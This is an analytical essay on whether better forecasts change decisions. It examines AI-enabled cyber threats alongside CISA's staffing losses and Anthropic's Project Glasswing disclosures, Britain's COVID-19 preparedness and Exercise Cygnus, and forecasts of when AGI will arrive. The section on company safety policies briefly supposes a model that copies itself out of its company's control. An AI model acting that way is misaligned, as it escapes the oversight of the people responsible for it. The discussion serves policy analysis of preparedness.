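A hedge fund can act on a forecast the same afternoon, but a ministry usually can't, and cheaper forecasts won't change that. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander doubts that politicians and the public will act on better forecasts, given how rarely people consult the AI they already have. His own response to two AI forecasts is an example. The forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, verified by monitoring data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was spending heavily on that goal, and he set the numbers aside because he thought the question was probably outside what the systems are good at. He may well have been right, but officials could use the same excuse to dismiss any unwelcome forecast about AI.

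Additional funding should therefore go mostly toward helping people use forecasts, with an exception for testing AI on conditional and long-range questions. This help includes more than emergency response. For example, Coefficient Giving was already seeking tools to explain the reasoning behind forecasts in its last forecasting call, because a record of accuracy often fails to convince decision-makers.

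Both sides have so far relied on anecdotes, many of them confidential, about how often forecasts change decisions. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote under Abramovitch's post that she is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making in the field. A trial that gave forecasts to some decision-makers at random and withheld them from others could measure how often forecasts change what people do. Vivalt also argues that research has already made forecasts more accurate. In her own work, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what remained, leaving roughly a sixth of the original error.

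## AI-enabled cyberattacks: many warnings, uneven response

Cyberattacks are a good test of the bottleneck argument because both warnings and responses can be measured. Testers time what AI models can do, and developers publish how many of the flaws they report get repaired. Between November 2025 and June 2026, a government laboratory, an AI company, Google and the security agencies of five countries issued warnings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main American body for acting on them. It defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps owners of power grids, water systems and other vital services defend theirs. By then, CISA had lost more than a quarter of its staff and had no permanent director.

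### The warnings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber ability by the length of task a model can complete. It sets self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length was doubling every eight months, and its February 2026 estimate of every 4.7 months. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend implied.

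Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Even at the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model then available for such work, so the true jump was perhaps smaller. But the forecasters underestimated AI progress, as those in the previous section repeatedly did.

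AISI acknowledges that the trend is based on few models and that it has few human timings for the six longest tasks. It also limits how much text a model may process per task, which understates what the newest models can do. In a separate test, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulation that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts. Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The results show that this ability is growing fast, but they give little indication of how much damage it would do to an organisation that defends itself.

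Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and withheld it from the public. In May, Semafor reported that Google had stopped the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and target a flaw that the software's developers didn't know about. The Senate minority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, for a national plan against AI-enabled hacking by the start of July. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* then reported that the security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had jointly urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly because AI could outpace existing defences within months.

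Several of these warnings were prompted by the same model, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be. The best evidence from outside Anthropic is AISI's tests of ability and Google's documentation of one case of actual use.

### CISA's capacity in the same months

| When | Warning | Position at CISA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates a doubling every 8 months | A 43-day government shutdown ends |
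| February 2026 | AISI revises this to 4.7 months | Funding lapses again on 14 February; the acting director changes |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Most staff are on furlough until the following week |
| May | Google reports criminals using AI on an unknown flaw | Officials consider shorter deadlines for repairs |
| June | The Five Eyes agencies issue their statement | New deadlines take effect in stages; CISA plans to hire hundreds |
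| November | | Two senators plan to delay the vote on a new director |

CISA's staff fell by 28% between January 2025 and March 2026, from 3,300 to 2,389, according to headcounts reported by MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. It had already dropped to 2,540 by May 2025. The usual claim that CISA lost a third of its staff in 2025 comes from an employee who estimated, in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025), that about 1,000 people had resigned or were on administrative leave. Some of the difference may be people on leave who were still on the payroll.

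The shutdown from February to April 2026 then left most of the remaining staff off work. Three days before it began, the acting director at the time, Gottumukkala (2026), testified that he planned to keep 888 of 2,341 employees at work, or 38%. On 25 March his successor, Nick Andersen, said about 40% were working, all without pay. In his written testimony, CISA (2026), Andersen warned that the shutdown could delay binding operational directives, which are CISA's orders requiring federal agencies to fix their systems. The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations* reports that six members of an expert team that hunts for intruders had resigned in a single day.

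Anthropic made its announcement 13 days after that testimony. By the time Andersen appeared before Congress again on 16 April, staff had returned, but CISA could pay for little except salaries. He said shutdown rules still barred much of the agency's preparatory work and outreach, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). CISA had also cancelled plans to take on summer interns from a government cyber scholarship scheme. The shutdown ended on 30 April.

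The administration wants to shrink CISA in the 2027 fiscal year. CISA's budget justification, as reported by AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, proposes a budget of $2.49 billion, a net cut of more than $385 million, and 867 fewer positions. The remaining 2,865 positions would still exceed the number of people CISA employed in March, so the proposal would mostly abolish empty posts and make the losses of 2025 permanent. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also end work on election security and the safety of chemical plants, and cut regional advisers and training for infrastructure operators. Congress may refuse, as it partly did the year before, when the White House asked for a cut of $490 million and Congress reduced it to between $130 million and $300 million, according to ASIS International, a body for security professionals.

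CISA has also planned to rebuild. According to a letter from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), Andersen announced in March that the agency would hire more than 300 people, but the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, expects rebuilding to take a year or longer after the Senate confirms a director. CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025. MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA* reports that the White House withdrew its first nominee on 27 April 2026 and named another, Michael LoSapio, on 9 November.

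At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio declined to say whether he would ask for a larger budget, arguing that more money doesn't necessarily mean more security. According to figures cited at the hearing, the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025 (MeriTalk, *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*). The same day, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one senator from each party planned to delay his confirmation vote. Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Even if they confirm him at once, the rebuilding would finish in 2028 under Mullin's timetable.

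LoSapio has a point about money, since none of these figures measures how well CISA protects anyone. CISA acted on at least one warning in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the hearing that in July it had identified a threat to water systems and sent people to brief the states, including her own, Michigan. She said the programme that did this was among those the new budget would cut.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

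Anthropic called its response Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), follows those flaws through the stages of repair. On 2 November the count stood as follows:

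1. Finding: Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws.
2. Confirming: outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw and judge how serious it is, had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009.
3. Reporting: maintainers had received 5,087 reports. Of these, 1,862 had passed the firms' review, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check.
4. Fixing: maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and released fixes for 629 flaws.
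5. Installing: everyone who runs the software has to update it. The dashboard has no count for this.

Only one candidate in six had reached a reviewer. About 4,100 flaws had passed review but had not been reported, though some duplicated known problems. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to do the work. Maintainers have fixed a slowly rising share of the flaws reported to them.

| Published count | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
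|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, all flaws | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 22 May, high or critical severity only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| About five months after launch, public ledger | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| 2 November, all flaws | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The May total comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The ledger count comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity has followed the project since its launch on 7 April but couldn't reconcile the ledger with the dashboard, which listed 421 fixes at the time. The middle of the series is therefore uncertain by a factor of two.

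Between May and November the share of reported flaws that had a fix doubled, while the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers received some 21 new reports a day and fixed about three. Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of fixes in May: maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public, some fixes go unrecorded, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. The 90 days have now passed for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, three in five would still be open. Unrecorded fixes and duplicate reports would lower that figure, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that it has since removed many duplicates from its totals. Overload still looks like the main explanation, as some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

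Organisations with paid staff and control of their own code did far better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic product, built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These figures come from Anthropic, which has products to sell, but its explanation is plausible. The companies were repairing their own code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

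A released fix protects only those who install it. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which is about as specific as a warning can be. CyberScoop quotes CISA officials citing a Verizon report that organisations in general fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose to 43 days. In the cost-loss model, the hit rate for these flaws is effectively 100% and responsiveness is about a quarter, so this is the clearest case so far of response as the bottleneck.

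### Shorter deadlines for federal agencies

By May, American officials were considering tighter deadlines for repairing government systems. On 2 June the president signed an executive order on AI security. In it, he asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing and told several agencies to strengthen cyber defences, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*. CISA issued its directive on 10 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement and six weeks after its funding returned.

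The directive sorts flaws by four tests: whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. A flaw that meets most or all of these must be fixed within three days. Federal deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws, about 1% fell under the three-day rule, and more than 60% could wait for the next routine upgrade.

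This addresses a staff shortage better than demanding faster work would. The four tests are a rough forecast of which flaws attackers will use, and they let staff postpone the majority that can wait. The officials behind the directive hope it will not add work overall. Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start using the new procedures, a deadline eight months after the Mythos announcement.

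Agencies may not yet have the capacity to meet the three-day deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, welcomed the clarity of the rules but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could manage it yet. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, thinks that generally only large organisations have the resources.

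### Why Anthropic could act sooner than the government

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. In late May it still hadn't released the model generally, saying that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic was better placed to act than most who receive warnings in this field, because the warning came from its own tests, it owned the model, and its managers could restrict access without needing a vote or a budget.

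The restriction was also much easier than the measures the government faced. It repaired nothing and only gained time, since Anthropic itself expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. It may also have brought commercial benefits. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the whole project a fantastic piece of public relations. Anthropic later said its role was gradually shifting from finding flaws to getting fixes written and installed. Its ability to decide quickly helps less there, because volunteers and thousands of separate organisations have to do the work.

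Disbelief in the threat seems to have been a minor obstacle to government action. The shutdown came from a dispute over immigration enforcement. The first nominee for director faced opposition from a senator who reportedly objected to the cancellation of a Coast Guard contract with a shipyard in his state. Nextgov/FCW traces the budget cuts to long-standing resentment of CISA's work on the 2020 election and on false information online. A more accurate forecast of AI hacking would not have settled any of these disputes. The shutdown continued for 23 days after the Mythos announcement, which was about as vivid as a warning can be without an attack.

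This partly counts against the credibility argument. The executive order and the directive came after a model had demonstrated the ability, although AISI's trend estimates had pointed the same way for months. Officials apparently needed convincing about the ability, and a more trusted forecast might have convinced them earlier. Credibility also matters when agencies pass warnings on. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that many of CISA's long-standing partners in critical infrastructure no longer trust it to provide guidance or help. It attributes this to layoffs, frozen programmes and political attacks, not false alarms, so better forecasting would probably not win that trust back.

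### What a correct forecast in late 2025 could have changed

Suppose that in November 2025 someone had convinced CISA, correctly, that within six months a model would be finding thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. CISA's most useful response would have been to issue its directive earlier. It already had the authority, and the new rules didn't require new funding. If it had issued them on 10 January, before its funding lapsed, the 180-day period would have ended on 9 July instead of 7 December. Five months of faster repairs to the most dangerous flaws in federal systems would have been a real gain, even if some agencies had missed the deadlines.

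With a credible forecast, CISA might also have kept more people at work during the February shutdown. The law lets staff who protect life and property keep working, and the forecast could have justified classifying more employees as essential. They would have worked unpaid, and most outreach would still have been forbidden. A forecast could not have given CISA a confirmed director or money to hire, and the agency has no authority over the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

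The forecast would not have needed to be very accurate either. Earlier deadlines made sense whether cyber ability was doubling every eight months or every 4.7. They made sense even without a forecast, because the repair figures showed how many known and exploited flaws organisations were leaving open. Refining the estimate would probably not have changed any decision within CISA's power.

Donors had more freedom because they did not need Congress. With five months' notice, a foundation could have paid people to check flaw reports and help maintainers write fixes. Donors can still pay for confirming and fixing flaws, the steps that have fallen furthest behind, though they can't restore CISA's budget. Anthropic has a partnership for this purpose with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. Some of the money could come from the forecast-triggered pledges that Sempere proposes.

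### The argument that the threat is overstated

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He thinks the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, finds it odd that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed, and objects that the company asks for trust while withholding the details. AISI's results are partial evidence against his view, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated attacks, but those simulations don't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in real software. If Schneier is right, attackers could already get comparable help from other models, so the danger isn't necessarily smaller, and restricting Mythos achieved less than it seemed to.

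Other sceptics have looked at the number of flaws found. In the spring, VulnCheck, a security company, searched the public records of software flaws and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. That was too early to show much, because details normally stay private for up to 90 days, and by November Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 such records. Garrity, who also works for VulnCheck, raises a more lasting problem, which is that Claude rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers, who are responsible for the code, therefore disagreed with at least 44% of Claude's high or critical ratings. Garrity also cites the developer Daniel Stenberg, whose project received five findings from Mythos, only one of which was a real vulnerability. Garrity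 still considers such tools very valuable, though his employer sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first.

False alarms of this kind use up response capacity, because an overloaded volunteer who spends a weekend on an overrated bug can't spend that time fixing a more important one. More accurate severity ratings would therefore be worth funding even if response is the bottleneck, since they would direct scarce repair work to the flaws that matter. Better predictions of which flaws attackers will use would help in the same way. Another estimate of how fast models are improving would help the people doing the repairs much less.

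Faster repair of flaws that criminals already use is cheap, and it is worthwhile however good AI becomes at hacking. Keeping a useful model off the market, or forcing operators to take systems offline for emergency repairs, costs far more and may not be justified if the sceptics are right about the threat as a whole. To decide on those measures, governments would need forecasts of actual losses with and without them. AISI says its tests don't show how well AI's hacking abilities would work against real, defended systems.

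## COVID-19: preparedness on paper and the will to act

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how much harm a late response can do, which the cyber case can't show because nobody yet knows how damaging AI-enabled cyberattacks will be. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) uses the pandemic as a cautionary tale for an AI crisis, and Britain has examined its response in great detail. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, can compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and give sworn evidence. Its first report, in 2024, covered the country's preparations before 2020, and its second, in 2025, covered the decisions politicians made once the virus had appeared.

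Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, concludes that in 2019 the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. At the time, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that it was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The government had general warnings, since pandemic influenza headed its register of national risks. It also had a national strategy and had rehearsed for a pandemic.

### What Exercise Cygnus found

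The rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, ran for three days in October 2016. It involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved governments, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together an area's emergency services, councils and health bodies. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) is the internal report on the exercise, completed in July 2017 and made public three years later. In the scenario, a new influenza virus affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise began in the seventh week of the response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it.

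The evaluators thought the command structure was sound but the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of all the plans. The 2011 national strategy referred to some organisations that no longer existed, and some bodies had nothing in writing and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them. Public Health England's emergency managers could advise the forums in the exercise, but said they could not give every forum that much help in a real pandemic.

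Cygnus tested the capacity to respond much more than the will to act. British planners divide the response to an influenza pandemic into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery, and the exercise concentrated on treatment and escalation. It therefore skipped the weeks in which somebody has to decide that the threat is real. The organisers also scheduled the meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee. Ministers chaired these meetings, but the exercise couldn't show whether they would have called them themselves.

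One of the lessons concerned the will to act. The evaluators found that participants had based decisions on unsubstantiated assumptions about how the public would react, especially to mass burials and to rationing hospital treatment across the population. Ministers' readiness to act depends partly on what they think people will accept. The evaluators recommended research into public reactions, which would amount to forecasting how people would respond if particular measures were taken. Such forecasts could directly raise responsiveness, though they have little to do with predicting the threat more accurately.

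### What officials did with the findings

The first known cluster of cases in Wuhan came just over three years after Cygnus. Accounts of what Britain did in that time conflict. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on every one. But The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight were still incomplete in Scotland when Covid arrived, including checking that staff's protective masks and similar equipment fit, and expanding social care. According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the inquiry's first report found that the government had learnt no lessons from the exercise.

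The claim that "no lessons" were learned from Cygnus seems too strong. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* reports that the exercise was said to have prompted ministers to draft emergency legislation, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Bill they rushed through the Commons in 2020. The government's own claim is also weaker than it sounds, because officials can start work on a recommendation without finishing it.

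The bill may have been easier to finish because a few lawyers can draft it once and set it aside until someone needs it. Fitting masks and running spare places in care homes cost money every year, and Hallett finds that health and social care were already working close to or beyond their limits in normal times. Three examples can't establish that recurring work is less likely to get finished, but that is what to expect if preparations have to compete with daily services for the same staff. Cygnus faced similar competition, as officials began planning it in 2014 and then postponed it to deal with Ebola.

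Funding another exercise or report on weak points may therefore add very little. Cygnus had already revealed the shortage of surge capacity (the ability to expand services quickly), but Britain needed someone with a budget and a deadline to fix it.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

The inquiry's first report also found that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". Western Standard quotes this line and connects it to the government's acute focus on influenza. Coronaviruses had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and MERS outbreaks from 2012, so planners had reason to consider a coronavirus pandemic. This forecasting failure counts against the view that warnings are already good enough.

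The forecast got the scale of the disaster roughly right, though it expected a different type of virus. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the UK recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid by the end of 2023, which is within the range that Cygnus used. The comparison is rough because those deaths occurred over nearly four years, and lockdowns and later vaccines limited them. Still, a better estimate of a pandemic's possible death toll would hardly have changed the preparations.

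Planners also made a mistake that had little to do with which virus came. The Independent reports that they focused on coping with a pandemic's impact, treated some illness and death as inevitable, and did not consider suppressing the disease. The Department of Health and Social Care confirms that the organisers did not design Cygnus to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. That gap would have mattered in a severe influenza pandemic too. Arguing for a coronavirus scenario might have exposed it, but only by making planners examine a different response, which a higher stated probability alone would not have done.

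The value of preparing for a particular threat depends on how likely that threat is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government can prepare for one threat, which averts 60% of the loss if that threat comes and 15% if a different one does. Or it can spend the same money on general capacity, such as spare staff and flexible laboratories, which averts 40% of the loss whatever comes. If q is the probability that the particular threat is the one that comes, specialising averts an average share of 0.15 + 0.45q. This is more than general capacity averts only when q is above about 56%.

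At q = 70%, specialising averts 46.5% on average, slightly more than the general approach, but leaves the country badly exposed three times in ten. A perfect forecast of which threat is coming would raise the average to 60%, a large gain, so forecasting and capacity can be worth more together than separately. But forecasters would have to predict the kind of emergency years in advance, and AI-enabled threats come in more kinds than pandemics do. If forecasters can't be more than about half sure which kind is coming, general capacity is the better investment in this example.

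### The lost month and the late lockdown

The inquiry's second report covers what happened after specific warnings arrived, and summarises the response by the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK government advised people on 16 March 2020 to isolate if ill, quarantine as households and keep their distance from others. It imposed a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. According to modelling that the inquiry accepts, a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England alone by 1 July.

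The deaths attributed to the one-week delay equal about a tenth of all deaths involving Covid recorded across the whole UK by the end of 2023. The estimate comes from modelling events that did not happen. It also stops on 1 July, so it doesn't show how many of those people would have died in a later wave, and it doesn't subtract any harm from a longer lockdown, though the inquiry argues that earlier action might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

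The week's delay separates will from capacity unusually well, because the government presumably had about the same officials, hospitals and police on 23 March as on 16 March. Most of the estimated difference therefore comes from the timing of the decision.

The previous month, February 2020, was an even clearer failure, and the inquiry called it "a lost month". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no Cobra meetings, and government activity slowed during the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Ministers could reasonably have hesitated over a lockdown, but holding meetings, counting protective equipment and planning for school closures would have taken so little effort that, by the cost-loss rule, they were worthwhile even if a serious epidemic had seemed unlikely.

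This seems to strongly support the bottleneck argument, though the inquiry's explanation for the delay partly supports the other side. It finds that all four governments did not appreciate the scale of the threat or how urgently they had to respond. In other words, they had received the warning but did not fully believe it. The quality of the advice they received also contributed to the delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says that "groupthink", the tendency of a group's members to think alike, often undermined advice in the years of preparation. When the governments received clear and compelling advice to lock down, they did so.

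Misleading assurances from the health department, and the general view that Britain was well prepared, made the lack of urgency worse. Ministers had poor forecasts of both the virus and their own country's performance. Cygnus had provided a better forecast of that performance in 2017. If ministers in February 2020 had believed its finding that capacity was insufficient, they would have had a reason to act sooner, even without knowing more about the virus.

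Weak capacity can also reduce the will to act. None of the four governments had adequately prepared for a national lockdown, examined its wider effects or worked out how to end it. Leaders who have only one drastic measure available, and no plan for ending it, have good reason to put it off. Better preparation would have given them less drastic measures to use earlier. In the model, such preparation lowers C, the cost of acting, as well as raising *a*.

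By the autumn, nobody in government could doubt that the virus was dangerous. Yet the four governments had paid too little attention to the possibility of a second wave and had done very little contingency planning. Outlook India's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the inquiry called the later failures to learn from the early mistakes "inexcusable" and criticised a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government. These later failures are the best evidence in the inquiry's findings that a poor response can remain the main obstacle even after governments accept that a threat is real.

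### Why preparation is underfunded

Hallett recognises that only elected politicians can decide how much to spend on preparing for emergencies, and that they may be tempted to concentrate on the problem in front of them. Preparation costs money now, for an event that may never happen or may come under a different government. Voters can see a relief payment but not the deaths that a well-stocked warehouse prevented. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has a weak motive to fill the warehouse, even when doing so is plainly good value.

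AI companies face a related problem. Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these companies' published safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and withholding those that lack safeguards. The policies barely cover how companies, cloud providers, regulators and operators of vital services would work together after prevention fails. For example, they contain no shared procedure for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory, or for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further.

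Mengesha's explanation is that the benefits of readiness are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or pay for staff on standby. Suppose a company could pay 3 a year for a team that prevents an expected 20 in harm, of which only 2 would have fallen on the company. Society would gain 17, but the company would lose 1, so it doesn't hire the team. Each company also has a reason to wait for others to pay. He adds that managers dislike written rules about when to shut a product down, because such rules expose trade-offs they would rather not discuss and take away their freedom to decide in the moment.

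Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, which Coefficient Giving helped to fund. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents on AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools) and sorted 142 passages under 16 indicators. Coverage was strongest where safety fits what Microsoft sells, such as security products and tools for verifying an agent's identity. It was weaker for binding red lines, emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents, all of which could cost the company money or limit its freedom. This fits Mengesha's account, but the study covers only one company, and the researchers could assess only what Microsoft had chosen to publish.

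Public forecasts, like response capacity, have diffuse benefits and may be underfunded for that reason, so the argument about diffuse benefits doesn't settle which to fund. Mengesha cites experimental games, based on climate tipping points, in which players have to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, cooperation collapses, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. He concludes that companies and governments should tell each other what they would do in a crisis. But the experiments also support forecasting, because a credible estimate of the threshold would remove some of the uncertainty that stops people cooperating. His remedy could start sooner, since companies and governments can disclose their plans now, whereas a credible estimate may not be available for years.

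### Measuring responsiveness in advance

Britain's mistaken confidence in 2019 is a warning for anyone who wants to rate countries' readiness for AI-enabled threats. The most developed proposal comes from Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They divide the features of a society that affect its resilience into three groups:

- vulnerability, meaning background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on online services;
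- coping capacity, meaning what a country can use in the immediate aftermath, such as incident-response teams and medical stockpiles;
- adaptive capacity, meaning longer-term measures that reduce the risk, such as training security specialists or requiring safer software.

Each group has indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues applied them to Australia and relied on the 2021 Global Health Security Index for much of the biological part. The index gives each country a percentage score and a world rank on many aspects of its readiness for outbreaks. For instance, a country gets full marks for its epidemiology workforce if it has at least one field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people.

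Several of Australia's ratings look different beside figures on actual resources and practice from the same assessment.

| Area | Rating | Resources or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Top tier in a UN agency's index | 15% of government bodies met required practices in 2024 |
| Health-system capacity | 5th in the world | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people; average for rich countries 4.6 |
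| Epidemiology workforce | 100% | 2 of 6 surveyed hospitals in Queensland had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the past year |
| Oversight of risky biological research | 2nd in the world, with a score of 50% | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

The figures in each row measure somewhat different things, so they don't prove the ratings wrong. A country can score half the available marks and still rank second in the world if almost all others score lower. But the figures suggest that a country looks better when assessors check whether it has a policy or a profession than when they check what people do. Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall score because they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable data for other countries. They also note that their assessment describes a single moment. Such a description can go out of date quickly.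 CISA, for example, lost more than a quarter of its staff in 14 months.

Scores like these need testing against outcomes, and the pandemic makes that possible if each country's recorded deaths are adjusted for age and under-reporting. Covid killed mainly older people, and countries with thorough testing and good records counted more of their deaths. Rich countries tend to have older populations, better records and higher scores, so unadjusted figures could make preparedness appear useless or even harmful. There are no comparable outcomes for AI yet. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies that do well on their indicators have fewer or less severe incidents.

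More fundamentally, the framework measures capacity but hardly measures willingness to act. None of its prototype indicators records whether a country's leaders have used their powers promptly after a warning. The closest is the rate at which organisations install security fixes, which reflects both capacity and willingness. Counting relevant passages in organisations' documents does not fill this gap. In the Microsoft study, the indicator for risk thresholds had the most matching passages of the 16 indicators, yet the researchers found that binding red lines were a weak area.

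Past behaviour is a better guide to the will to act. A government could publish how long it took to act on each serious warning and which recommendations from its last exercise it has completed. Unlike Cygnus, its exercises could start with an ambiguous early signal and leave ministers to decide when to meet. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. Such a body could check for itself whether departments had completed recommendations, rather than rely on their assurances. A philanthropic funder could pay for the same work on AI, on a smaller scale.

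These records would still be most useful for judging decisions that are made often and require little sacrifice. A country faces something like a lockdown perhaps once in a generation, so nobody can calculate how often its leaders would order one in time. Mengesha instead proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios, each stating a trigger, an action and the resources set aside for it. Participants could also post a bond, which they would forfeit if the trigger came and they did nothing. The bond would give outsiders some evidence beforehand that participants intended to act. Without such a penalty, the registry could repeat Britain's mistake. Mengesha warns that organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, and that others may then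 mistake those plans for readiness.

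## AGI timeline forecasts and government planning

People planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, don't agree on how to define it. Britain's pandemic planners at least agreed on what a pandemic was, though they prepared for the wrong virus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically valuable work, and lists several rival definitions. Governments care when AGI will arrive because it could make many AI-enabled threats worse at once.

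### How far apart the forecasts are

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AI meets the platform's own, fairly low, criteria | About 2033 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |
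| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
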